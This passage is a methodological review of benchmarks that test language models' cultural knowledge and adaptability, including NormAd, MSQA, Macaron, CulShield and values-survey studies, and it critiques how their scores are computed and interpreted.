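The norms come from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, a resource that several Australian organisations created to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Its compilers interview members of communities around the world, and community experts, religious leaders and academics check the entries. Rao and colleagues gave these norms to GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote a rule, a value and a short story for each label. For neutral stories, they took norms from a country in a different cluster of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their values and historical heritage. They told the model to leave out nationalities, places and any explanation of the custom.

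GPT-4 then checked whether each story was relevant to its rule. Rao and colleagues regenerated the stories that did not fit their labels, and after three rounds they had 2,726. They discarded 73 of these because the rule did not match the Cultural Atlas and 20 because the value was not a more general form of the rule. Two graduate students repeated these last two checks on 144 stories and agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4.

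The results were less reassuring when crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India checked 300 stories, with three workers reviewing each one. When shown the rule, the majority agreed with the label 87% of the time. They found the value relevant to the country's norms in only 76% of cases, so the middle level of context may sometimes mislead a model.

### Retrieving a norm and reasoning with it

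Rao and colleagues' headline result is that the best models scored below 82% when given the rule and below 60% when given only the value and country. The first figure is for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that scored 81.8%. GPT-4 scored 87.6%, but they left it out of the headline result because it had helped create the stories. In the detailed results, the three best models scored 59% to 63% with the value and country, slightly above the headline figure, and 51% to 56% with the country alone.

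The three levels are meant to show why a model fails. When the prompt states the rule, the model only has to compare the character's conduct with it, so a wrong answer is a failure of reasoning. When the prompt gives only the country, the model must also retrieve the norm from its training. If it does well with the rule and badly without it, the likely problem is retrieval.

Two of GPT-3.5's mistakes show the difference. In a story much like Michael's, Chris eats everything on his plate in a culture where guests should leave a little food. GPT-3.5 judged this acceptable when given only the value, but answered correctly when given the rule. In another story, Anna brings her host 11 roses, which follows the rule to give an odd number of flowers other than 13. GPT-3.5 judged this unacceptable even when given the rule. Gift-giving was the hardest of the four topics in NormAd, partly because its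 norms often depend on details of number, colour and presentation.

Rao and colleagues also ran the stories with no context, which lets readers calculate the gain from the cue. The figures below are the share of correct answers for each label, averaged over the three labels.

| Model | No context | Country | Value and country | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 49% | 60% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 54% | 58% | 81% |
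| Llama-2-70B-chat | 52% | 34% | 49% | 69% |

On NormAd, naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy by five points and Mistral's by six, but lowered Llama's by 18. Even without a country cue, the models could get most of the accuracy they had with one. NormAd's accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to adaptability unless the score without context is reported alongside them.

The best models also did better on stories from English-speaking countries, such as the United States, than on those from the African-Islamic cluster, which includes Saudi Arabia. Weaker models did badly everywhere. Larger size and better post-training helped most with English-speaking and European norms. Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to models making better use of Western cultural cues, but it also appeared when the prompt contained the rule, so that a model did not need to know anything about Saudi Arabia.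 Either the Saudi stories are harder, or models are worse at applying a rule that conflicts with their usual answer.

### What the neutral stories do to the score

A later audit changes how to interpret the drop between levels. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a corrected release of the benchmark, with 2,615 stories. They point out that a neutral label depends on the rule, which the country version of the prompt leaves out. Alex's story is neutral because the rule is about compliments and sharing a meal has nothing to do with them. When the prompt gives only "Mexico" in place of the rule, nothing in it indicates that compliments are relevant. A model may then reasonably answer that sharing a meal is acceptable, but the benchmark scores that answer as a mistake.

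On average, the seven models identified 47% of neutral stories when given the rule, 14% when given the value and country, and 5% when given only the country. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified none when given only the country. Since 30.5% of the stories are neutral, its score could not have exceeded 69.5%. It scored 65.3%, so it was right on about 94% of the stories that weren't neutral.

Singh and colleagues also made the models choose between yes and no on the non-neutral stories. They report the results as Youden's J, which is a + b − 1 for a model that is right on a share a of the yes stories and a share b of the no stories. The model's average accuracy on the two kinds is therefore (J + 1)/2, which the table gives next to accuracy on the original task.

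| Model | Task | Rule | Value and country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| | Yes or no | 98.3% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| | Yes or no | 98.2% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Original | 74.5% | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| | Yes or no | 92.6% | 84.4% | 75.8% |

On the original task, Gemini appears to lose more than 27 points when it has to retrieve the norm. On the yes and no stories it loses about four, so it can retrieve and apply nearly all the etiquette that NormAd covers. GPT-5.6 Luna loses about 20 on those stories. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gemini reasoned before answering and Luna did not. Even so, the original scores don't show most of the difference between a model that retrieves these norms and one that often fails to.

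Defining "neither" does not fix the task. With a one-clause definition, the share of neutral stories that models identified rose by 33 percentage points when the prompt stated the rule, but by only 12 when it gave only the country. The definition also lowered accuracy on the other stories at every level. Singh and colleagues recommend scoring separately whether a rule applies and whether the character followed it. In their tests, this worked for the two frontier models, but the five small ones tended to call a rule irrelevant when the character had broken it. For a benchmark of many models, the simplest solution is to drop the neutral stories whenever the prompt omits the rule.

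### Other scores since 2024

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on all three labels. The models scored 42.8% to 55.8% without the rule and 63.5% to 79.2% with it. Always answering yes would have scored 35.8%. In a further experiment, two small models exchanged feedback before answering, and a larger one settled any remaining disagreement. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 scored 63.7% and 68.9% alone but 79.7% after debating. The prompts in that experiment included the rule, so debating helped the models apply a norm rather than retrieve one.

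*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) reports GPT-5's scores on the stories with and without the country's name, excluding the neutral stories. Naming the country lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 59.19% to 53.74%, but raised that of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, from 63.20% to 70.48%.

Borah and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training pushes models like GPT-5 towards Western defaults and makes them less responsive to a country cue. That is possible, but GPT-5's score is suspiciously low. Always answering yes would get about 52% on these stories, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older and far smaller model, averaged 75.8% on the same kind of task in Singh and colleagues' study. The low score could also come from a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers extracted the answers. Until someone repeats the test, the result is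 weak evidence that naming a country makes GPT-5 worse. The comparison is still the right one, and Singh and colleagues' much stronger results don't include it.

### What the labels can support

Rao and colleagues compare models with people, who scored 95.6% when given the rule and 91.6% when given the value and country. The first figure comes from two Indian graduate students who judged 480 stories. The second comes from nine graduate students, three each from India, China and South Korea, who judged 12 stories per country. With only 36 stories, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%, even if the stories were a random sample. Nobody tested people who were given only the country. These figures show that the task makes sense to people, but they are based on too little data to serve as a human ceiling for 75 countries.

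The stories have other weaknesses. A language model wrote them and may have made norms more clear-cut than they are in life. They are all in English, and the characters in the published examples have names like Sarah, Michael and Emily. These names are implicit cues that point away from Egypt or India, so the model being tested receives conflicting information about where the dinner takes place.

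Every label is also based on the Cultural Atlas, which gives the dominant customs of each country and leaves out much of the variation by region and class. A model that gave the right answer for a minority within the country would lose points. Because the labels have no other source, nothing in the benchmark can reveal the Atlas's errors.

NormAd's largest gap as a test of adaptability is that it does not pair countries. Each story comes with one country and one correct answer, so a model can be right just because the local norm matches its default. A better design would present Michael's dinner twice, for Egypt and for a country where guests are expected to finish their food, and give credit only if the model answered correctly both times. The stories already leave out the location, so this would mainly require new labels from people in the second country. This design would still test only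 the direction of the change between countries. Measuring its size would require ratings from many people in each country, like those Eriksson and colleagues used for everyday norms.

### Rewriting a sentence for another culture

Judging conduct is also easier than producing something suitable. *XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests production through culture-specific items, words or phrases whose meaning depends on a culture, such as "wedding ring" or "dating app". Its 1,098 American and British items come from the Cultural Atlas and CANDLE, a database of cultural knowledge. Three language models each wrote a sentence around every item, and two people picked the best.

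The benchmark's three tasks require a model to find the culture-specific item in a sentence, fill it in when the researchers have masked it, and replace it with something suitable for an Arabic, Chinese or Bengali setting. Native annotators wrote the reference versions, with separate ones for the two main Bengali-speaking regions, West Bengal in India and Bangladesh. If the original sentence describes a family planning a long drive to relax, a Bengali version might have rickshaw rides and street food instead. Annotators could also mark an item as impossible to transfer, such as a couple meeting through a dating app when the sentence is adapted for some Arab settings.

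Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were better at filling in Western items than at finding them. When partial matches counted, the best scores were 81.8% for filling in and 60.5% for finding. Both of these tasks concern knowledge of one culture, so only the replacement task is relevant to adaptability.

Kabir and colleagues scored replacements with BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. When the models wrote in English, their replacements averaged 35.1% for Chinese settings, 30.0% for Arabic, 31.0% for West Bengal and 28.9% for Bangladesh. When they wrote in the local language, the averages were 71.6%, 66.2%, 44.8% and 43.3%. Kabir and colleagues conclude that models adapt better in the target language. That may be true, but BERTScore values for different languages are not necessarily on the same scale. The metric also compares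 each replacement with a single agreed reference, so a low score may mean only that the model chose a different good answer. Kabir and colleagues accept, for example, that keeping the long drive would be just as valid in Bengali.

The Bengali results are more informative because they compare two sets of references for the same replacements. The instructions asked for a Bengali setting without specifying the region. Where the scores for the two regions differed significantly, they always favoured West Bengal, although Bangladesh has about 59% of Bengali speakers and West Bengal about 38%. Models tended to replace Christmas with the Hindu festival of Puja rather than Eid, and to use the word for "brother" usual in West Bengal. The average differences were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They still show that when a cue covers two populations, a model's output can fit one better than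 the other, which a single Bengali reference would not have revealed.

### Inferring the culture during a conversation

NormAd and XCR-Bench both state the culture, but users often leave it out. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* used units of measurement to quantify the gap between inferring a user's culture and acting on it. Units are standardised within most countries, so there is a clear right answer. For example, a user who has mentioned buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, should get a temperature in Celsius. Given one such hint, the best model in each family named the user's country about 80% of the time. Explicit guidance closed most of the gap for the larger models, but not for the smaller ones.

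*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) extends this to practical advice over several turns. It covers ten countries in East and Southeast Asia and 58 identities, such as Chinese Malaysians who follow Taoist and Buddhist traditions. GPT-5 mini plays a user with a particular identity and problem, and reveals the details in three to five stages. The model under test receives only the conversation. A judge, also GPT-5 mini, receives the user's identity, a list of taboos and the criteria for good advice.

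In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a hotel tea ceremony for the morning of his child's wedding. He first asks what the hotel should put in writing, and mentions only the ceremony, the elders and some extra fees. Two messages later, he says he will bring incense and an altar, and complains that the advice missed fire safety. The hidden taboos include burning incense indoors at a hotel banquet and holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month. A good adviser would have asked about ritual items before he mentioned them.

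Tan and colleagues ran 14,610 conversations with each of 18 models, half in English and half in local languages. The judge rated how helpful, honest and harmless the advice was, from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 4.28, and Mistral Small the lowest, 3.25. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of avoiding every hidden taboo and safety problem, at 91.0% of conversations, compared with 68.4% for Mistral Small. These scores combine cultural and general abilities. In the wedding example, advising the father to bribe someone or falsify the event's details would count as a failure in any culture.

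GPT-5 mini's first place calls for caution because the model also played the user and graded the answers. Tan and colleagues compared its ratings of 1,250 conversations with those of 42 people from the relevant regions. Its ratings were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while two people agreed that closely 87.5% of the time. But the best and worst models' scores differ by only slightly more than one point. The assistant had received the hidden information in those conversations, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the judge notices when a model fails to infer the user's culture. The benchmark's norms are also not independent of the earlier work, because its list of taboos includes entries from NormAd.

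Giving the assistant the hidden information resembles NormAd's comparison between levels of context. It raised the average rating by only 0.13 points and the share of conversations free of taboos and safety problems by 5.5 percentage points. If the judge is reliable, difficulty inferring the culture is a small part of why these models' advice falls short of perfect scores.

CultureConverse could also measure adaptation more directly. Tan and colleagues built it from 420 templates that do not mention a culture, and filled in each one for every identity. Researchers could compare the advice that different users receive for the same kind of problem, and ask people from each group whether the differences are appropriate. The published breakdown instead compares the quality of the advice. GPT-5 mini's average ratings for the 58 identities differ by up to 0.165 points, with lower scores for groups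 such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia.

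## The case for questions written by local people

NormAd's norms come from an Australian reference work, and a language model turned them into stories in English. Other researchers would have people who live in each country write the questions. One of their reasons is that a translated test still covers only what its original writers thought worth asking. Another is that whether a piece of advice suits a Malaysian Chinese wedding is a matter of judgment, while anyone can check a factual answer, such as the number of days between a death and a memorial rite, against a source.

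### Translated exams and local exams

Researchers often test models in languages other than English with translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions. The annotators judged that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the cultural tags they assigned, 86.5% were for Western culture, and nearly three quarters of those concerned the United States. One question asks which statement about American voters is false, and it would still test knowledge of American voters if translated perfectly into Yoruba.

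Global-MMLU, the resulting benchmark, offers the exam in 42 languages and separates the culturally sensitive questions from the neutral ones. The ranking of 14 models on the sensitive questions differed from their ranking on all the questions about twice as much as their ranking on the neutral questions did. This is partly because neutral questions make up 72% of the combined set and so largely determine the combined ranking. The sensitive questions mostly test knowledge of North America and Europe, because Singh, Romanou and colleagues kept the original questions and added no local ones.

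INCLUDE avoids translation by using existing exams from local institutions. According to EPFL's *Beyond translation*, an article from the Swiss university that led the project, the researchers gathered more than 197,000 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages, on subjects from literature to marine licensing. GPT-4o averaged about 77%. Models did worse on regional history than on world history in the same language, so a weak grasp of the language cannot fully explain their mistakes. But exams vary in difficulty between countries, so if a model scored 80% in Greek and 70% in Korean, it might know less about Korea, or the Korean exams might be harder.

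### Macaron's shared templates

*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) used the same 100 templates in 20 countries to make its questions comparable. A template is a question with blanks, such as how many of four listed gifts would suit a friend's wedding in a given country. Two native speakers per country filled in the blanks with things that most people there would recognise, and skipped templates that made no sense locally. They took the wrong options from the same culture, so that a model could not rule them out for looking foreign. They wrote each question in English and then translated it into their own language. Three other native speakers answered the translated questions, and all three chose the same option 91% of the time on average.

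Every template has labels for the reasoning it requires and the aspect of culture it concerns. The labels cover seven types of reasoning, including causal, spatial and mathematical, and 22 aspects of culture, from food to funerals. Using both labels together helps distinguish failures of reasoning from failures of knowledge. Suppose two models answer questions about food in Italy and Ethiopia, some of which need only one association while others involve counting.

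| | Italy, one step | Italy, counting | Ethiopia, one step | Ethiopia, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Model Y | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Both models average 70%, but model X's errors come from poor counting and model Y's from poor knowledge of Ethiopian food. Training on more Ethiopian text might help model Y but would do little for model X.

Elsetohy and colleagues tested 21 models, and 20 of them did worst on mathematical reasoning. The five hardest templates are all "how many" questions, with average scores between 36% and 42%. The easiest, at 92.5%, is about which country someone with a given surname was probably born in.

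The low scores on counting may reflect gaps in knowledge rather than bad reasoning. A model with an 80% chance of being right about each of four wedding gifts will be right about all four only 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>), even if it counts perfectly. Two mistakes may cancel out and still give the right total, but gaps in knowledge could explain much of why models averaged only 37.5% on the gift template. Elsetohy and colleagues acknowledge that these questions combine recall with calculation. Asking about each gift separately before asking for the total would show whether recall or calculation had failed.

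The results for individual aspects of culture also need careful interpretation. Naming was the easiest aspect, at 92.5%, but the surname template has the same score, which suggests that it is the only template for that aspect. Seven types of reasoning and 22 aspects make 154 combinations, more than the number of templates, and each country has only about 100 questions. Macaron is therefore better for comparing whole types of reasoning than for comparing individual combinations.

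Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest overall score on Macaron, 86.5%, while open-weight models averaged 58.0%. On multiple-choice questions, the open-weight models lost 6.8 points when the question was in the local language instead of English, and closed reasoning models lost 1.3. Macaron also turns each question into one true statement and one false one. Open-weight models judged 56.6% of single statements correctly, but got both statements in a pair right only 18.2% of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so these models must often have given the same verdict on both.

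### MSQA's local sources

Elsetohy and colleagues wrote Macaron's templates, so local people could choose the details of its questions but not the topics. In *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the topics also came from local sources. Native speakers of 11 languages searched encyclopedias, official documents, forums and folklore websites in those languages. They wrote 1,064 questions, each with one short answer that does not change over time. One question is how many times mourners strike a gong at the end of a funeral among the Murut, a people of Borneo.

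The 21 models had to write their own answers, in the language of the question, and each model went through the whole set five times. The main score rewards correct answers without encouraging models to guess. If C is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and A is its share of correct answers among the questions it attempts, the score is

F = 2CA / (C + A)

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 39.5% of all questions and 64.5% of those it attempted, and the harmonic mean of the two is 49.0. The table shows five of the models.

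| Model | Overall F | Declined | Chinese F | French F | Japanese F | Thai F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 2.6% | 56.8 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 1.7% | 44.5 | 66.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 17.8% | 43.9 | 67.8 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 38.8% | 11.3 | 68.9 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro (high) | 44.3 | 3.1% | 55.7 | 48.0 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

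Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's cultural knowledge depends on how much text about a place it has probably seen in training. Doubao, a Chinese model, fits that pattern, since it came close to Gemini in Chinese but fell far behind it in Japanese. They also attribute Claude Opus 4.7's sharp drop in Chinese and Thai to a gap in cultural coverage, which is less convincing. The model declined to answer 38.8% of all questions, and its predecessor scored 43.9 in Chinese. Opus 4.7 may simply have declined more often in those two languages.

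The questions are hard in English too. In one experiment, translating them into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, and adding web search results made almost no further difference. Of the 913 questions in other languages, Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43. Missing facts therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle than the language of the question.

MSQA's scores do not show what proportion of a culture's facts a model knows, because the researchers revised or replaced some easy questions. They had three models attempt each question five times and reviewed those the models answered correctly too often. Difficulty also varies by language. The Thai questions are easier than the Japanese ones, so Gemini's higher score in Thai is not evidence that it knows Thailand better than Japan. MSQA is better suited to comparing models within one language.

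### Recognising an answer and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) shows how a shared set of questions can import foreign customs. Its example is BLEnD, an earlier benchmark of everyday life, which asked about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. The paper's own benchmark, CAB-Igbo, covers only the culture of the roughly 30 million Igbo speakers in southern Nigeria. It has 296 questions on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. Native speakers checked every question and revised or removed any they could not agree on.

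Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version, which requires an explanation of two to four sentences. Uzor and colleagues compared the two on 59 questions, using prompts in English, Igbo and a mixture of both. GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time, but an Igbo linguist rated only 2.3% of its explanations fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% on multiple choice and 26.0% on explanations. None of the other six models got more than 4.5% of its explanations fully right.

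The multiple-choice scores probably overstate the models' cultural knowledge. With English prompts, even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 96.3% on the full set. The wrong options are meant to represent particular misunderstandings, such as a Western assumption or a Yoruba custom, but some are easy to rule out. One proverb is about sharing first with the extended family and then with the nuclear family. One wrong option is that it calls for strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which someone who had never heard of the Igbo could reject. Giving models the four options without the question would test for this problem, since a score well above 25% would mean that the options alone help identify the answer.

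The scores for explanations may be too low. One linguist graded all the explanations on a scale from 0 for a completely wrong, invented or blank answer to 2 for a fully accurate one. GPT-4o mini's average of 0.062 implies that about 96% of its answers scored 0. The linguist had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and gave every answer the same mark for accuracy as for richness of detail. A second rater might narrow the gap between the two formats, but the gap is so wide that much of it would probably remain.

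Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' explanations. They measured its agreement with the linguist by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 for the quality of the language but only 0.11 for factual accuracy. Gemini gave an average accuracy score of 0.57, while the linguist gave 0.05. Gemini may have missed many errors because, by the linguist's ratings, it could fully explain only about a quarter of these customs itself.

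A model can be a reliable judge when its task is narrower. In MSQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the reference answer and only checks whether a response contains it. It agreed with human annotators on 98% of 600 responses, and was no more lenient towards its own responses. The comparison with the judge used by Uzor and colleagues is limited, because they do not say whether it had the correct answers, and a short fact is easier to check than an explanation. Still, these results are a reason to give a judge answers from local people instead of having it rely on its own knowledge of the culture.

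### Knowing a custom and using it

The main objection to all three benchmarks is that they test cultural knowledge, not adaptability. The right answer to a question about Murut funerals is the same whoever asks, so a model can get full marks without changing an answer to suit the user.

Several studies have found models that know something about a culture but fail to use that knowledge. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, models worked out a user's country but answered in the wrong units. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that chose the correct meaning of a cultural term in a multiple-choice question and then mistranslated it. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) reports that models could define taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual politeness, but struggled to judge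 when it was appropriate.

Chen and colleagues reply that knowledge is necessary for cultural alignment, though not sufficient. Their example is a shopping assistant that recommends a Japanese condolence envelope. Envelopes for happy events that may happen again have a bow that is easy to retie, but condolence envelopes need a different knot. An assistant that does not know this can choose correctly only by luck, however much it has inferred about the customer. Getting a model to use what it knows may also be easier than supplying knowledge it lacks. In the translation study, models translated better when they were first asked to identify and explain the cultural terms. *CultureScope* (2025) found that a few cultural facts in the prompt could make answers worse, and that models improved only when they received enough of them.

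### A test that could decide

To decide between these positions, researchers would have to test both whether a model knows a fact and whether it uses that fact. In the envelope example, they could first ask the model which knot is right for a condolence gift, wording the question several ways and offering no answer options. Then, in separate conversations, a user in Japan and a user in a country with a different custom would ask for help with a gift to a bereaved family, without mentioning the custom. The model would pass only if its advice suited both users.

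Comparing models' pass rates for facts they know and facts they don't would show whether a knowledge test such as MSQA can substitute for a test of adaptability. It would be a good substitute if models passed on nearly all the facts they knew and almost none of the others. If the two rates were about equal, knowledge scores would not help predict adaptability. If the rate for known facts were clearly higher but well short of 100%, a benchmark would have to test both knowledge and adaptability. Researchers could also add the missing facts to the prompt, as NormAd does with its rules, to check whether lack of knowledge was the obstacle.

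*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test, although it does not pair users from different cultures. Its benchmark, CulShield, covers about 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some questions ask about a taboo directly, such as whether a green hat is a suitable gift for a Chinese man (it implies that his wife is unfaithful). Others hide the taboo in an ordinary request, and the model has to notice it. For two models, readers can calculate from the published results how often each respected the taboos it knew and those it did not know.

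| Model and language | Respected, if known | Respected, if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, English | 29% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini, Chinese | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini, Spanish | 34% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 31% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 47% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, Spanish | 34% | 48% |

At face value, these figures strongly support the objection, because the models behaved about the same or worse when they knew a taboo than when they didn't. But the measure of knowledge looks too generous. GPT-4o mini answered 76% of the direct questions in English correctly, yet it was counted as knowing 95% of the taboos. There are more than three direct questions per taboo, all with yes-or-no answers, so some of the "known" taboos may be lucky guesses. Also, only 2% to 8% of the taboos were counted as unknown. Both models are small by current standards, and a stricter test of what a newer model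 knows could give a different result.

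## The case that current scores are unreliable

A test of taboos counted lucky guesses as knowledge, so it was hard to tell which taboos GPT-4o mini knew. Critics find similar problems across research on culture in language models, and argue that a published score often depends as much on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the handling of refusals as on the model. If so, rankings of models partly reflect researchers' choices. Most of the critics' evidence comes from surveys of values, and much of it concerns the method of one widely cited study.

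### GPT models on a map of national values

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel created to compare countries' values. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, obedience to authority, family and national pride, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. Sweden is at the self-expression end, and Russia is near the survival end.

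A country's position depends on ten survey questions. They cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and the qualities children should learn. Principal component analysis, a method that condenses many answers into a few weighted sums, reduces the ten answers to two numbers, PC1 and PC2. Tao and colleagues then rescale these to get the coordinates:

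x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The two sums capture only 39% of the variation in individuals' answers. The score is the straight-line distance on the map between a model and a country, so a smaller number means closer alignment.

With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues then told it that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country, and repeated this for 107 countries and territories. The mean distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the model moved closer to 71% of the countries and territories. Naming Jordan reduced the model's distance from Jordan to 0.36, but naming Finland increased its distance from Finland to 2.43.

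The researchers asked each question in ten versions, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero and ran each prompt once.

### Testing three assumptions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that evaluations of cultural alignment rely on three assumptions. The first, stability, is that a model's cultural alignment does not depend on superficial features of the test. The second, extrapolability, is that alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would. They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral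 Large.

One stability test used 180 questions from international surveys, each with four answer options and human data from the same 15 countries. One question asks how important religion is in the respondent's life. The test either reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts in answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Moving "very important" from the top of the list to the bottom could therefore change a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

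People's answers can also depend on the order of the options, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how much the same changes would affect people's answers. The study shows that a model's position is uncertain, but not that models are less stable than people.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested seven kinds of prompt change on four families of open models. They measured the share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer. This share averaged 0.936 when they swapped words for near-synonyms and 0.913 when they rephrased the instructions, but 0.407 when they reordered the options. Answers to opinion questions were less stable than answers to factual ones (0.328 against 0.485 when the options were reordered). The factual figure is surprisingly low for questions with a fixed right answer, so the exact size of the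 effect needs confirmation. Still, the ten wordings in Tao and colleagues' study differ only by synonyms, the kind of change that affected answers least.

### Preferences between cover letters

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models reveal through their decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of technology-sector job application letters in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The styles came from the six dimensions of national culture proposed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The five models then rated 100 pairs of letters per dimension. The researchers varied the test in four ways, and the table shows the number of dimensions on which each change made a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

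| Change to the test | Dimensions affected | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 3 of 6 | 0.168 |
| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 of 6 | 0.088 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.367 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 of 6 | 0.770 |

The rows don't all use the same measure, but together they show that a claim such as "this model prefers collectivist applicants" can depend on the format. Not all the changes were as trivial as Khan and colleagues suggest. The hiring manager in their prompt works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the other two roles have no such description. This wording could easily favour letters with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on that dimension.

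Adding a single answer option can change whether a model appears biased. Earlier research used questions that forced GPT-4o to choose between two options, and found that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair among 11 countries. It favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included one. GPT-4o may still be biased, since a neutral option also lets a model avoid the question, so neither format is enough on its own.

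### Generalising from a few dimensions

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models, which answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as people from those countries. They then clustered the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again by their scores on every smaller set of dimensions. If one or two dimensions were enough to characterise a culture, clustering by those alone would produce nearly the same groups as clustering by all six.

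With few dimensions, the match was close to chance. It rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, only when the sets included most of the dimensions. Some of that rise is automatic, because a set of five dimensions already contains most of the information in all six.

The same thing happened with the human data, so the result is a reason for caution about short surveys, not evidence of a defect in language models. A model that adapts well on questions about religion may adapt badly on questions about authority, just as two countries can agree on one and differ on the other. A benchmark should report results separately for each topic and not treat ten questions as a measure of a whole culture.

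### Can a prompt steer a model?

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the 180 survey questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A second prompt, optimised by a program using half of the human data, reduced the ratio to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a population than a model answering as one of its members.

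The first ratio is doubtful. If two countries typically differ by about 0.114 on the scale from 0 to 1, a ratio of 6.14 implies a distance of 0.70, but no answer can be more than 0.5 away from a national average in the middle of the scale. The two figures may come from different calculations, or reversed scales or missing answers may have inflated the distances.

The comparison also puts models at a disadvantage, because the human data summarise a whole population while a model picks one option per question. Individual people would do badly on such a test too. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, the national average is in the middle, and every citizen's answer is as far from it as the scale allows.

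In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) avoided this mismatch by asking models what share of a population would choose each option. They put the ten questions from the Inglehart–Welzel map to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, repeated each prompt ten times and averaged the replies. On their version of the map, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the 40 countries' real positions. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.

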